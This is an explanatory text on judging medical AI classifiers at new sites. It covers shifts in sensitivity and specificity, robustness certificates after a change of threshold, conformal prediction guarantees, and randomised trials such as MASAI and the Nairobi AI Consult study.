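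Nobody interviewed these patients to establish who had the disorder, so the true accuracy in general practice is unknown. Von Schrottenberg and colleagues conclude that specificity must have been much higher there and sensitivity probably lower. For instance, a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 97% would fit the results if 15% of the patients had the disorder. The hospital in the retinal example can check its share of flagged patients in the same way. But a plausible estimate, such as the 8.5% above, doesn't show that the borrowed figures are right.

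### A heart classifier in pregnant women

A classifier that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) lost nearly half of its sensitivity in a new group of patients. It is designed to detect a weak heart, one whose main chamber pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested it on 13,960 adults at four US health systems, using ultrasound scans as the reference standard. In *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues (2026) then tested the version that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared on 1,820 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Israel, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States.

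| | US adults | Pregnant or recently pregnant women |
|---|---|---|
| Typical age | 66 | 31 |
| Prevalence of a weak heart | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Sensitivity | 84.5% | 46.1% |
| Specificity | 83.6% | 96.8% |
| Chance of ranking a diseased person above a healthy one | 92% | 86.5% |

The classifier missed 69 of 128 women with a weak heart. Prevalence can't explain this because it was almost the same in both groups. The area under the ROC curve, in the last row, doesn't depend on the threshold and fell only moderately. Sensitivity dropped while specificity rose, so the threshold was probably too high for these women. If the scores of diseased and healthy people followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold halfway between the two averages would have given roughly 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

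Adedinsewo and colleagues also suspect the threshold, because the developers chose it using mostly much older patients, and suggest that pregnant women may need their own. But sensitivity varied widely between countries, from 76.5% in Nigeria to 31.6% in Israel and 22.2% in Pakistan, where the classifier found only 4 of 18 cases. The Pakistani hospital used a different make of ECG machine, estimated heart function by eye and sometimes used handheld scanners, so equipment and reference errors may explain part of its result. They are less likely to explain the Israeli result, because that hospital used the same make of machine as most of the other sites. It had only 19 cases, however, so chance could have had a large effect.

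A newer version, trained on more patients, including more young women, raised overall sensitivity to 64.1%. It found all 17 cases in Nigeria but again only 4 of 18 in Pakistan. Most women in the study had symptoms or gave their doctors some other reason to suspect heart disease. Results might differ again if clinics screened every pregnant woman.

The loss isn't always so large. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of software that looks for bleeding in the skull, found that the sensitivity of commercial systems was about 8 percentage points lower in clinical use than in controlled tests. For retinal screening, *From validation to public health impact* cites a review of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%. The review counted only gradable images, and results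 varied with the camera and the country's income level. A hospital can't tell from an average across many clinics whether its own results will be better or worse.

### Certificates after a change of threshold

A hospital that finds it is missing too many cases may lower the operating threshold. This changes the certified classifier, because the threshold determines which scores count as "disease". In randomized smoothing, the threshold is part of the certification procedure. The two-class version in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) compares each noisy copy's score with 0.5 before counting the votes.

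In the hypothetical model, suppose the hospital lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.5.

| Hypothetical group | Correct, threshold 0 | Correct and certified, threshold 0 | Correct, threshold −0.5 | Correct and certified, threshold −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | 97.7% | 93.3% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Early disease | 69.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Healthy | 91.9% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 65.5% |

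Among 1,000 people with advanced disease, 4,000 with early disease and 95,000 healthy people, the lower threshold finds about 620 more cases but also produces about 9,800 more false alarms. Certified sensitivity improves, but certified specificity falls by 16 percentage points. The vendor's old figures for certified accuracy therefore no longer apply to the product in use.

Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.5 leaves certificates for "disease" valid, since a score that stays above 0 also stays above −0.5. Certificates for "no disease" may not remain valid. For example, if a healthy eye has a score of −0.7 and alterations can move it anywhere between −1.2 and −0.2, the "no disease" result is certified at a threshold of 0. At −0.5, the classifier still reports no disease for the original photograph, but some alteration could now cause a false alarm. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect,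 preserving certificates for "no disease" but possibly invalidating those for "disease".

The vendor can sometimes recheck the certificates with little computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that many methods calculate lower and upper bounds on the score before turning them into a yes or no. If the vendor has kept those bounds, it only has to compare them with the new threshold. But if the verifier stopped once it had an answer for the old threshold, the bounds may be too loose for the new one, and the vendor would then have to run the verifier again.

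For randomized smoothing, the vendor can store the score of each noisy copy and recount the votes. The stated error probability assumes that nobody used those scores to choose the threshold. If somebody did, the vendor should generate new noisy copies.

Correcting probabilities for prevalence can unintentionally change the threshold. Suppose the hypothetical software was trained at 50% prevalence and flags people with a probability above 0.5. After correction to 5% prevalence, the same people have probabilities above 0.05. If the hospital moves the cut-off to 0.05, the software flags the same people as before and all the certificates remain valid. If the hospital leaves the cut-off at 0.5, the software flags only people whose original probability was above 0.95 and misses many more cases.

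The choice of cut-off depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, so it can't be determined from the prevalence alone. Flagging everyone above 0.05 minimises expected harm if a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while a cut-off of 0.5 does so only if the two are equally bad. The hospital has to judge how the two harms compare before it can say which classifier needs certifying.

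Retraining the network on local patients also requires new certificates. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reused earlier results to certify modified networks up to 4.1 times faster, but only when they closely approximated the original, as compressed versions do. A network retrained to recognise early disease should give different answers for patients near the threshold, so the old results would help least with those patients.

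## Guarantees about groups of patients

After retraining, the vendor can certify the new network on each patient's photograph, but those certificates won't show how many patients get a correct result. Other formal guarantees address this, but each holds for a defined population, so the hospital has to check whether its patients belong to that population.

### A confidence interval for sensitivity

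The simplest such guarantee comes from counting. The hypothetical retinal classifier detected 460 of 500 diseased eyes, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity of about 89% to 94% by the Clopper–Pearson method. A classifier with sensitivity at the lower limit would detect 460 or more of 500 diseased eyes only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper limit would detect 460 or fewer just as rarely.

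The method assumes correct labels and patients drawn independently from the population of interest, but nothing about how the classifier works. If only 20% of the hospital's cases are advanced, as in the earlier model of disease severity, the true sensitivity there is 74.9%, far below the interval. Testing more of the vendor's patients would narrow the interval but not move it closer to 74.9%.

### Split conformal prediction

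Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. NNV3 applies the same technique to random alterations of one image, but here the random draws are patients. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and a separate group of labelled calibration patients:

1. Give each of the $n$ calibration patients a score, for example 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means a poor fit.
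2. Choose the permitted failure rate α and compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, rounding up. The $k$-th smallest score is the threshold.
3. For a new patient, return every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A photograph with a 40% probability of disease gets both diagnoses, and one with a 20% probability gets only "no disease".

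Write $C(X)$ for the set returned for image $X$. The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration patients and the new patient is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the set contains the true diagnosis if the rank is 90 or lower. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which returns larger sets.

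The 90% is also an average over possible groups of calibration patients, whereas a hospital would usually calibrate once. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue. With 10 calibration images, 19% of calibrations gave a coverage below 85%. This is close to the expected rate. With ten images, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, so coverage is below 85% when all ten fall in the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which has a probability of $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. With 200 images, such large shortfalls disappeared.

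### How high coverage can hide missed disease

Suppose the software returns only "no disease" for all of the hospital's 100,000 hypothetical patients. That set is correct for the 95,000 healthy patients, so coverage is 95%, but the software misses all 5,000 patients with referable disease.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, give the general limit. If the prevalence is π, overall coverage of $1-\alpha$ ensures only that the sets include "disease" for a share

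$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\pi}\right)$$

of the people who have it. At 5% prevalence, 95% coverage ensures nothing for them and 99% coverage ensures 80%. Ensuring 92%, the hypothetical classifier's sensitivity, would take an overall coverage of 99.6%.

Their audit used a model that predicted death within two years from clinical data, and 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died in that period. Patients whose prediction set contained only "low risk" received no human review. Adjusting the scores to the local death rate cut the share of patients needing review from 100% to 42.5%, but on average, 39% of those who later died then went unreviewed. Overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%.

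Uneven coverage also occurs with medical images. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports 90% coverage for chest X-rays overall, but 84% in one class and 92% in the other. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026), coverage of a rare class in oral cancer images ranged from 44% to 76%, although the overall target was 80%.

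In two-class tasks, coverage also doesn't determine how often the software gives a correct single diagnosis, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) illustrates. Software can reach 90% coverage by giving a correct single diagnosis to 80% of patients, both diagnoses to 10% and a wrong one to 10%. It can also reach 90% without giving any patient a correct single diagnosis, by giving both diagnoses to 90% and a wrong one to 10%.

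### Coverage within each class

The remedy is to calibrate each class separately. Calibrating the "disease" threshold only on diseased patients gives

$$P\big(\text{disease} \in C(X) \mid Y = \text{disease}\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and healthy patients do the same for "no disease". With two classes, this amounts to choosing an operating threshold. The software can clear a person only if the probability of disease is below a cut-off, and on average at most a share α of diseased people fall below it.

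Han, Qu and colleagues note in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) that this guarantee needs exchangeability only within each class. It therefore still holds when only the prevalence of the disease changes, but it can fail when a larger share of the patients with the disease are at an early stage.

The drawback of separate calibration is that it needs enough patients with the disease. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine, because with eight the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. The software then has to include "disease" in every set, so it can't rule out the disease for anyone. At 5% prevalence, a random sample needs nearly 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least nine with the disease. In the lung cancer audit, where each calibration group contained about seven deaths, separate calibration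 reduced the share of deaths released without review from 39% to 1.7%, mainly by sending 95.6% of all patients to review.

### Risk control for missed disease

Risk control limits an error that clinicians choose, such as the share of people with a disease whom the software classifies as disease-free. Conformal risk control limits this error on average over possible calibration groups. Learn-then-Test, a stricter procedure, keeps the error below the limit with a stated probability for the calibration group used. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) found the stricter procedure more cautious in its experiments, as expected.

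For the hypothetical retinal classifier, the vendor could fix a new operating threshold, count the misses among 500 diseased eyes not used to choose it, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the miss rate. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, the vendor can accept no more than 16 misses, or 3.2%. At the current threshold, the classifier misses 40. A vendor that tries several thresholds must also allow for the chance that one of them passes by luck.

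In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) applied this approach to chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. They counted an error as serious when a severe condition led to a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for melanoma. Adding a penalty for such errors cut their rate on the X-rays from 4.68% to 0.54%, but tripled the average loss across all decisions, measured on a scale set by experts. The data supported a claim of at most 5% serious errors for the X-rays and the skin images, but did not support a claim of at most 1% for any of the three image types.

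Their retinal result shows how little a perfect score can prove. The method made no serious errors on 65 people with severe retinopathy. When there are no errors among $n$ people, the upper limit on the error rate is

$$1 - \eta^{1/n},$$

where η is the permitted probability of a false claim. With η = 0.05 the limit would be 4.5%. But Li and Yu were testing about 500 claims at once, so they lowered η to about 0.0001, which raised the limit to 13.2%. Supporting a claim of 1% would have taken 918 severe cases without an error.

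### Weighting for a known shift

If the new population differs from the calibration patients in a known way, the vendor can give some of those patients more influence over the threshold. For a pure prevalence shift from 50% to 5%, each diseased patient gets a weight of 0.1 and each healthy patient a weight of 1.9, the same ratios as in the correction of predicted probabilities. For a shift in the images themselves, the weight is

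$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

or how much more common an image like $x$ is at the new site. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) proposes this for brain scans from different scanners.

Image weights rely on covariate shift, the assumption that people with the same image have the same probability of disease at both sites. They also require every kind of image at the new site to occur at the old one. If the new site's camera tinted every photograph, this condition would fail because the calibration set would contain no tinted photographs to weight.

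Weighting for the wrong kind of shift can do harm. Li and colleagues also tried a method for prevalence shifts on a second lung cancer model, which used imaging features. The method released 84.5% of the patients who later died, compared with 41% for ordinary conformal prediction.

### Tests at new sites

*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) reports the test closest to the hypothetical example. The study calibrated several networks on 366 photographs from one Indian collection, then tested them on two other collections, IDRiD and Messidor-2. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours on tissue slides from three clinics. Coverage failed at two new clinics, but calibrating on 1,000 images from those clinics restored it. *High performance white blood cell classification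 using ensemble CNNs* likewise recalibrated on 1,000 images from a new collection.

Two studies that didn't use images give the widest range of results. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* is about pancreatic cancer, and *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) is about kidney disease.

| Task | Test data | Calibrated locally? | Target | Coverage |
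|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy grade | Same collection | Yes | 90% | 91–96% |
| Retinopathy grade | IDRiD | No | 90% | 66–86% |
| Retinopathy grade | Messidor-2 | No | 90% | 63% and 68% |
| White blood cells | New collection | Yes, 1,000 images | 90% | 90.2% |
| Pancreatic cancer subtype | New cohort | No | 95% | 84.7% |
| Pancreatic cancer subtype | New cohort | Yes, 37 patients | 95% | 98.4% |
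| Kidney disease | Another hospital's records | No | 90% | 22–25% for some models |

The sets were least reliable for severe retinopathy. For one network, they contained the correct grade for only 30% of IDRiD's severe photographs. Restricting the sets to runs of neighbouring grades, such as "moderate or severe", raised this to 71%. A set that omits "severe" may still include "moderate", which also calls for a specialist, so these errors don't necessarily lead to missed referrals.

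Local calibration can restore coverage without making the software useful. In the pancreatic cancer study, the method calibrated on 37 local patients gave no definite answer for 61% of the other patients. Weighting hadn't helped there either, leaving coverage at 84.7%.

In the kidney study, two models gave a single diagnosis to almost every patient at the new hospital, and about three-quarters of those diagnoses were wrong. The study presents the fall in coverage as a clear warning that the population has changed. A hospital would see the fall only after obtaining the true diagnoses, and until then the single-diagnosis sets would look reassuring.

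### Certificates for every population within a distance

Some certificates cover a set of populations, often defined using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance between paired images when each image in one population is paired with an image in the other so that the average is as small as possible.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each image once before classifying it. The guarantee rests on the same argument as randomized smoothing. If $A$ is the accuracy of this noisy classifier on the original population, its accuracy on any population within an L2 Wasserstein distance ε is at least

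$$A - \left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right).$$

With σ = 0.25 and an accuracy of 92%, the guaranteed accuracy is 76% at a distance of 0.1, 24% at 0.5 and zero at 1.5. Noise of one grey level changes a 224 × 224 colour photograph by a distance of about 1.5, so the guarantee would be worthless for a population whose images differed only by this barely visible noise.

Unlike an ordinary robustness certificate, which limits the change to each image, this one limits the average change, so a few images can change a lot if most change little. Kumar and colleagues also measured distance by shifts in colour or brightness, which lets visible changes count as small. This distance is finite only if the second population consists of exact recoloured or brightened copies of the first. They tested this on 32 × 32 everyday photographs, not medical images.

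The distance between two images with different diagnoses is infinite. A population with a different prevalence of disease would therefore fall outside the guarantee, because matching it to the original population would pair some diseased people with healthy ones. The vendor of the hypothetical classifier could avoid this by certifying sensitivity on diseased eyes and specificity on healthy eyes separately.

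Changing diagnoses cause a more serious problem in Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, which states the bound

$$\text{average loss at the new site} \le \text{average loss at the old site} + \rho L.$$

Here ρ limits the Wasserstein distance between the two sites' images, and $L$ is a Lipschitz bound on how fast the loss, a measure of error, changes with the image. The paper assumes covariate shift, but its proof treats neighbouring images as if they had the same probability of disease. The bound therefore fails for a classifier that always reports "no disease". The classifier's answer never changes, so $L$ is zero and the bound implies that its error can't rise. But the error doubles if the new site has twice as many images with signs of disease.

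*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) measures the shift between two populations with the Hellinger distance, which compares how often the same cases occur in each. In its experiments, an earlier Wasserstein certificate from *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) quickly became useless as the shift grew. But the Hellinger distance is also limited, because it reaches its maximum when two populations have no images in common, which a new camera could easily cause.

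A hospital would struggle to estimate the distance between its patient population and the vendor's. Photographs of different people's eyes differ greatly even within one clinic, so a distance estimated from a few hundred photographs would probably exceed any useful ε. Calculating the distance that Kumar and colleagues use also requires local diagnoses, and a hospital that had those could measure the classifier's accuracy directly. The certificate makes more sense when engineering limits the shift, for example when a manufacturer guarantees how far a camera's colours can drift.

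### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose 2,000 of the hospital's photographs show a haze that never occurred in the vendor's data, and the classifier classifies them all as free of referable disease. If the haze is harmless, the classifier has detected 4,600 of 5,000 cases, or 92%. If the haze is a sign of referable disease, it has detected 4,600 of 7,000, or 66%. The photographs and the classifier's outputs are the same either way, so the hospital cannot calculate from them which figure is right.

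*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at a new site without an assumption that fixes how diagnoses there depend on the images. This is true even with complete knowledge of the old site's images and labels and of the new site's images. A guarantee for every possible shift would be useless because it would have to allow for the worst case.

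Two common assumptions about how patients differ between sites can give conflicting estimates of prevalence and sensitivity. Suppose a hospital knows only that the classifier flagged 12.2% of its patients, compared with 50% in the vendor's test. If only prevalence has changed, 5% of the patients have the disease and sensitivity is still 92%. If instead each classifier result carries the same probability of disease as in the vendor's test, 92% of flagged patients and 8% of cleared patients have the disease, so prevalence is 18% and sensitivity is only 62%. Garg and colleagues prove that such conflicts can remain even when researchers know the full distribution of images at both sites.

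Their own method estimates a classifier's accuracy from the share of images on which it is confident. In their tests, the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but they acknowledge that it must fail for some shifts.

Han and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction sets. Without labelled patients from the new site, software can always cover every class by returning all diagnoses, but no rule can keep the sets as small as possible under every shift. They propose labelling some patients at the new site. To achieve 90% coverage in each of two classes with 95% confidence overall, their procedure needs at least 42 labelled patients per class before it can exclude any diagnosis. If 5% of people have the disease, finding 42 of them would take a random sample of about 840.

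### Protecting a patient at a new clinic

Each guarantee needs different assumptions to protect someone at a clinic that supplied none of the data:

| Guarantee | What has to be true at the new clinic |
|---|---|
| Robustness certificate for one photograph | The classifier's answer is correct, and any alteration stays within the radius |
| Confidence interval for sensitivity | Diseased patients resemble those in the test |
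| Split conformal prediction | Patients resemble the calibration patients, including in prevalence |
| Coverage of diseased patients, or control of missed disease | Diseased patients resemble those used for calibration |
| Weighted conformal prediction | The shift is of the assumed kind, and the weights are right |
| Wasserstein certificate | The population lies within the certified distance, measured with diagnoses unchanged |

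Only the robustness certificate does not depend on patients resembling each other, because the software computes it from the patient's own photograph. But it protects the patient only if the classifier's answer is correct, which is what the patient needs to find out. The guarantees based on labelled patients address correctness, but only as a rate across a group, and most of them fail if somebody tampers with the new photographs.

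A hospital can combine the two approaches by measuring certified sensitivity on its own patients instead of relying on the vendor's figure. Under the assumptions given earlier for this measure, the lower confidence limit would hold for similar future patients even if someone altered every photograph by an amount within the certified radius.

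## From correct classification to patient outcomes

Even if a hospital has measured certified sensitivity on its own patients, it knows only how often the classifier detects disease. For the hypothetical retinal classifier to help save a patient's sight, a member of staff has to see the result and make a referral, a specialist has to have an appointment free, the patient has to attend, and the treatment has to do more good than harm. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, call this sequence the test-treatment pathway. They warn that a change in treatment is good evidence of better health only if the test is more accurate than existing ones and the new treatment helps the people who get it.

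### Where a correct result stops helping

Suppose the hospital's staff refer 90% of the people flagged, and 70% of those referred attend. Of the 4,600 people whose disease the hypothetical classifier detects, 2,898 then reach a specialist. A perfect classifier would bring that number up by 252, while raising attendance to 80% with the existing classifier would bring it up by 414. Under a worst-case attack within the certified radius, the classifier would still detect at least 4,300 cases, but at the same 90% referral and 70% attendance rates, only 2,709 of those 4,300 people would reach a specialist.

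Some results change nothing because clinicians don't act on them. Staub and colleagues mention a trial in which Canadian emergency departments introduced a rule for deciding who needs a CT scan of the head. The rule didn't reduce the number of scans. In another trial, scans for low back pain made doctors more confident in their diagnoses without changing their treatment plans.

Treatment may also be unavailable or ineffective. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* notes that even a test with 99% accuracy may not improve patients' health if no effective treatment exists. Such a test may likewise not help a patient who can't get an appointment for treatment.

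A test that finds cases other tests miss is harder to judge, because those cases may be milder. MRI finds additional spots of breast cancer that ordinary imaging doesn't show, and surgeons often remove more tissue as a result. Staub and colleagues say it isn't clear that the larger operations help. A retinal classifier that detected fainter lesions would raise a similar question, because the additional patients it identified might have earlier disease than the patients in treatment trials.

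The harm from a missed case depends on what else would reveal it. Staub and colleagues give the example of a rapid clotting test during surgery, where a false negative should do little harm because doctors who see abnormal bleeding will give blood products anyway. But a person with retinopathy may have no symptoms and might not be checked again until the next screening.

A diagnostic test's accuracy and the changes it makes to treatment are poor substitutes for measuring patients' health. *Systematic review of the effects of care* cites an analysis of a large sample of randomised trials of diagnostic tests, in which a test's effect on further tests and treatments did not correlate with its effect on patients.

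### The MASAI trial of breast screening

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal practice. In the other, software decided whether one radiologist or two would read it.

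*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists used the software, Transpara, which gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the 7.2% of examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read nearly all the others. The software also marked suspicious areas on images with a score of 8 or more, but radiologists were instructed to finish reading the image before turning the marks on. Radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

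The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of cases.

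| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

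The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, defined as no more than a 20% increase in the rate of interval cancers. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening met the criterion because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20. But the trial didn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the result is compatible with a change from 35% fewer to 18% more.

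Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless presents the result, a difference of 11 cancers, as a 12% reduction, and quotes a radiologist who calls the reduction clinically relevant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but chance could explain that difference too, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08.

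The effect on workload is much clearer. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain double reading because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

Hernström and colleagues don't mention a robustness certificate. The women's safety depended on radiologists checking the software's suggestions and on a fallback to the standard reading, which was used for the 342 examinations the software failed to analyse. A certificate wouldn't have helped those women, because the software produced no result to certify.

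### Why interval cancers matter more than accuracy

*Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology* (Farber, Houssami and colleagues, 2022) explains that most interval cancers cause symptoms and tend to grow faster than cancers found at screening. Preventing them is therefore likely to matter to patients. They also come to light even if everyone who read the mammogram overlooked the same sign, so they are a useful check on image-based labels. But some are not the reader's mistake, because they didn't exist at the time of screening or couldn't have shown up on a mammogram.

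*Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark* reports that a low rate of interval cancers was one predictor of a later fall in breast cancer deaths in randomised trials of screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". But a small difference in the rate may not lead to a measurable difference in deaths.

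Sensitivity is less reliable because it can rise without helping anyone. In MASAI, it was the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total found at screening or in the interval afterwards, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group. Suppose all 76 additional cancers were overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm, and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93. Sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, but the only effect on patients would have been unnecessary treatment.

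Farber and colleagues therefore compare the change in cancers found at screening with the change in interval cancers. If the first number rises and the second falls, the new method is probably finding dangerous cancers earlier. If it finds more cancers but the number of interval cancers stays the same, the additional ones may be harmless or slow-growing. One randomised trial in Italy had that result for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

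In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may or may not have helped. The types of cancer found are mixed evidence of benefit. Among cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, AI-supported screening found 12 more of the highest grade and no more of the lowest grade. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Hernström and colleagues say that only longer follow-up can confirm whether the next screening round finds fewer advanced cancers.

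The published results don't include deaths from breast cancer, and the radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes that the trial didn't evaluate other long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. The trial tested one product with one make of mammography machine in one country. It tested radiologists working with the software, so its results don't show what would happen if the software were used without them.

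### AI advice in Nairobi clinics

A trial in Kenya shows how difficult it is to find out whether better decisions make patients healthier. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult, a tool based on the language model GPT-4o, in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). AI Consult writes advice instead of assigning a category, but like a diagnostic classifier, it can help patients only if someone acts on its output and the action works.

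The clinics' patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and often no senior colleague to consult. While an officer types notes, the tool checks them and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. Physicians then judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death.

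Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could have reversed the direction of the difference if more of the patients with the tool came from clinics where treatment often fails. The patients were spread unevenly, since one clinic had 1,088 with the tool and 401 without it.

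Michigan Public's news report *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (July 2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted, and readers could easily mistake it for a difference in the observed failure rate, which was slightly higher with the tool.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The researchers' estimate of the effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

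The written records improved much more clearly. Physicians graded the notes from 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating with the tool were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so better notes may not mean that patients received different care. Agweyu and colleagues separately examined the prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs and the management of high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition, and found no evidence of improvement in any of these areas. Some of the patient groups involved were small, so the study could have missed moderate improvements.

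A benefit could also take longer than 14 days to appear. The news report describes a baby whose fast heart rate triggered an alert. The officer listened to the baby's heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If the officer had missed the defect, the baby might still have seemed well 14 days later, in which case the trial would have recorded no treatment failure.

### How clinicians rely on AI output

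Clinicians can accept wrong output or reject correct output. In Nairobi, rejecting good advice seems to have been the bigger problem. Physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At most 195 of those were cases where the officers followed the advice fully, so at least 521 involved ignoring some or all of it.

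MASAI's radiologists also often overruled the software. They had instructions to recall women in the highest-risk group, about 1% of examinations, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. If they had recalled every woman with a score of 10, about 3,800 women would have had further tests instead of 1,110.

Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists' trust may have grown with experience, and that this is one reason why the increase in cancer detection was 20% among the first 80,000 or so women but 29% in the whole trial, though chance could also explain the difference. The researchers let radiologists see the risk scores to make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. But a low score might also lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer, and low-scoring images usually had no second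 reader.

Software can also bias people towards its answers, as it did with the school students in Baltay and colleagues' knee X-ray study. Clinicians know more and so are better able to resist, which means the effect may not be the same size for them.

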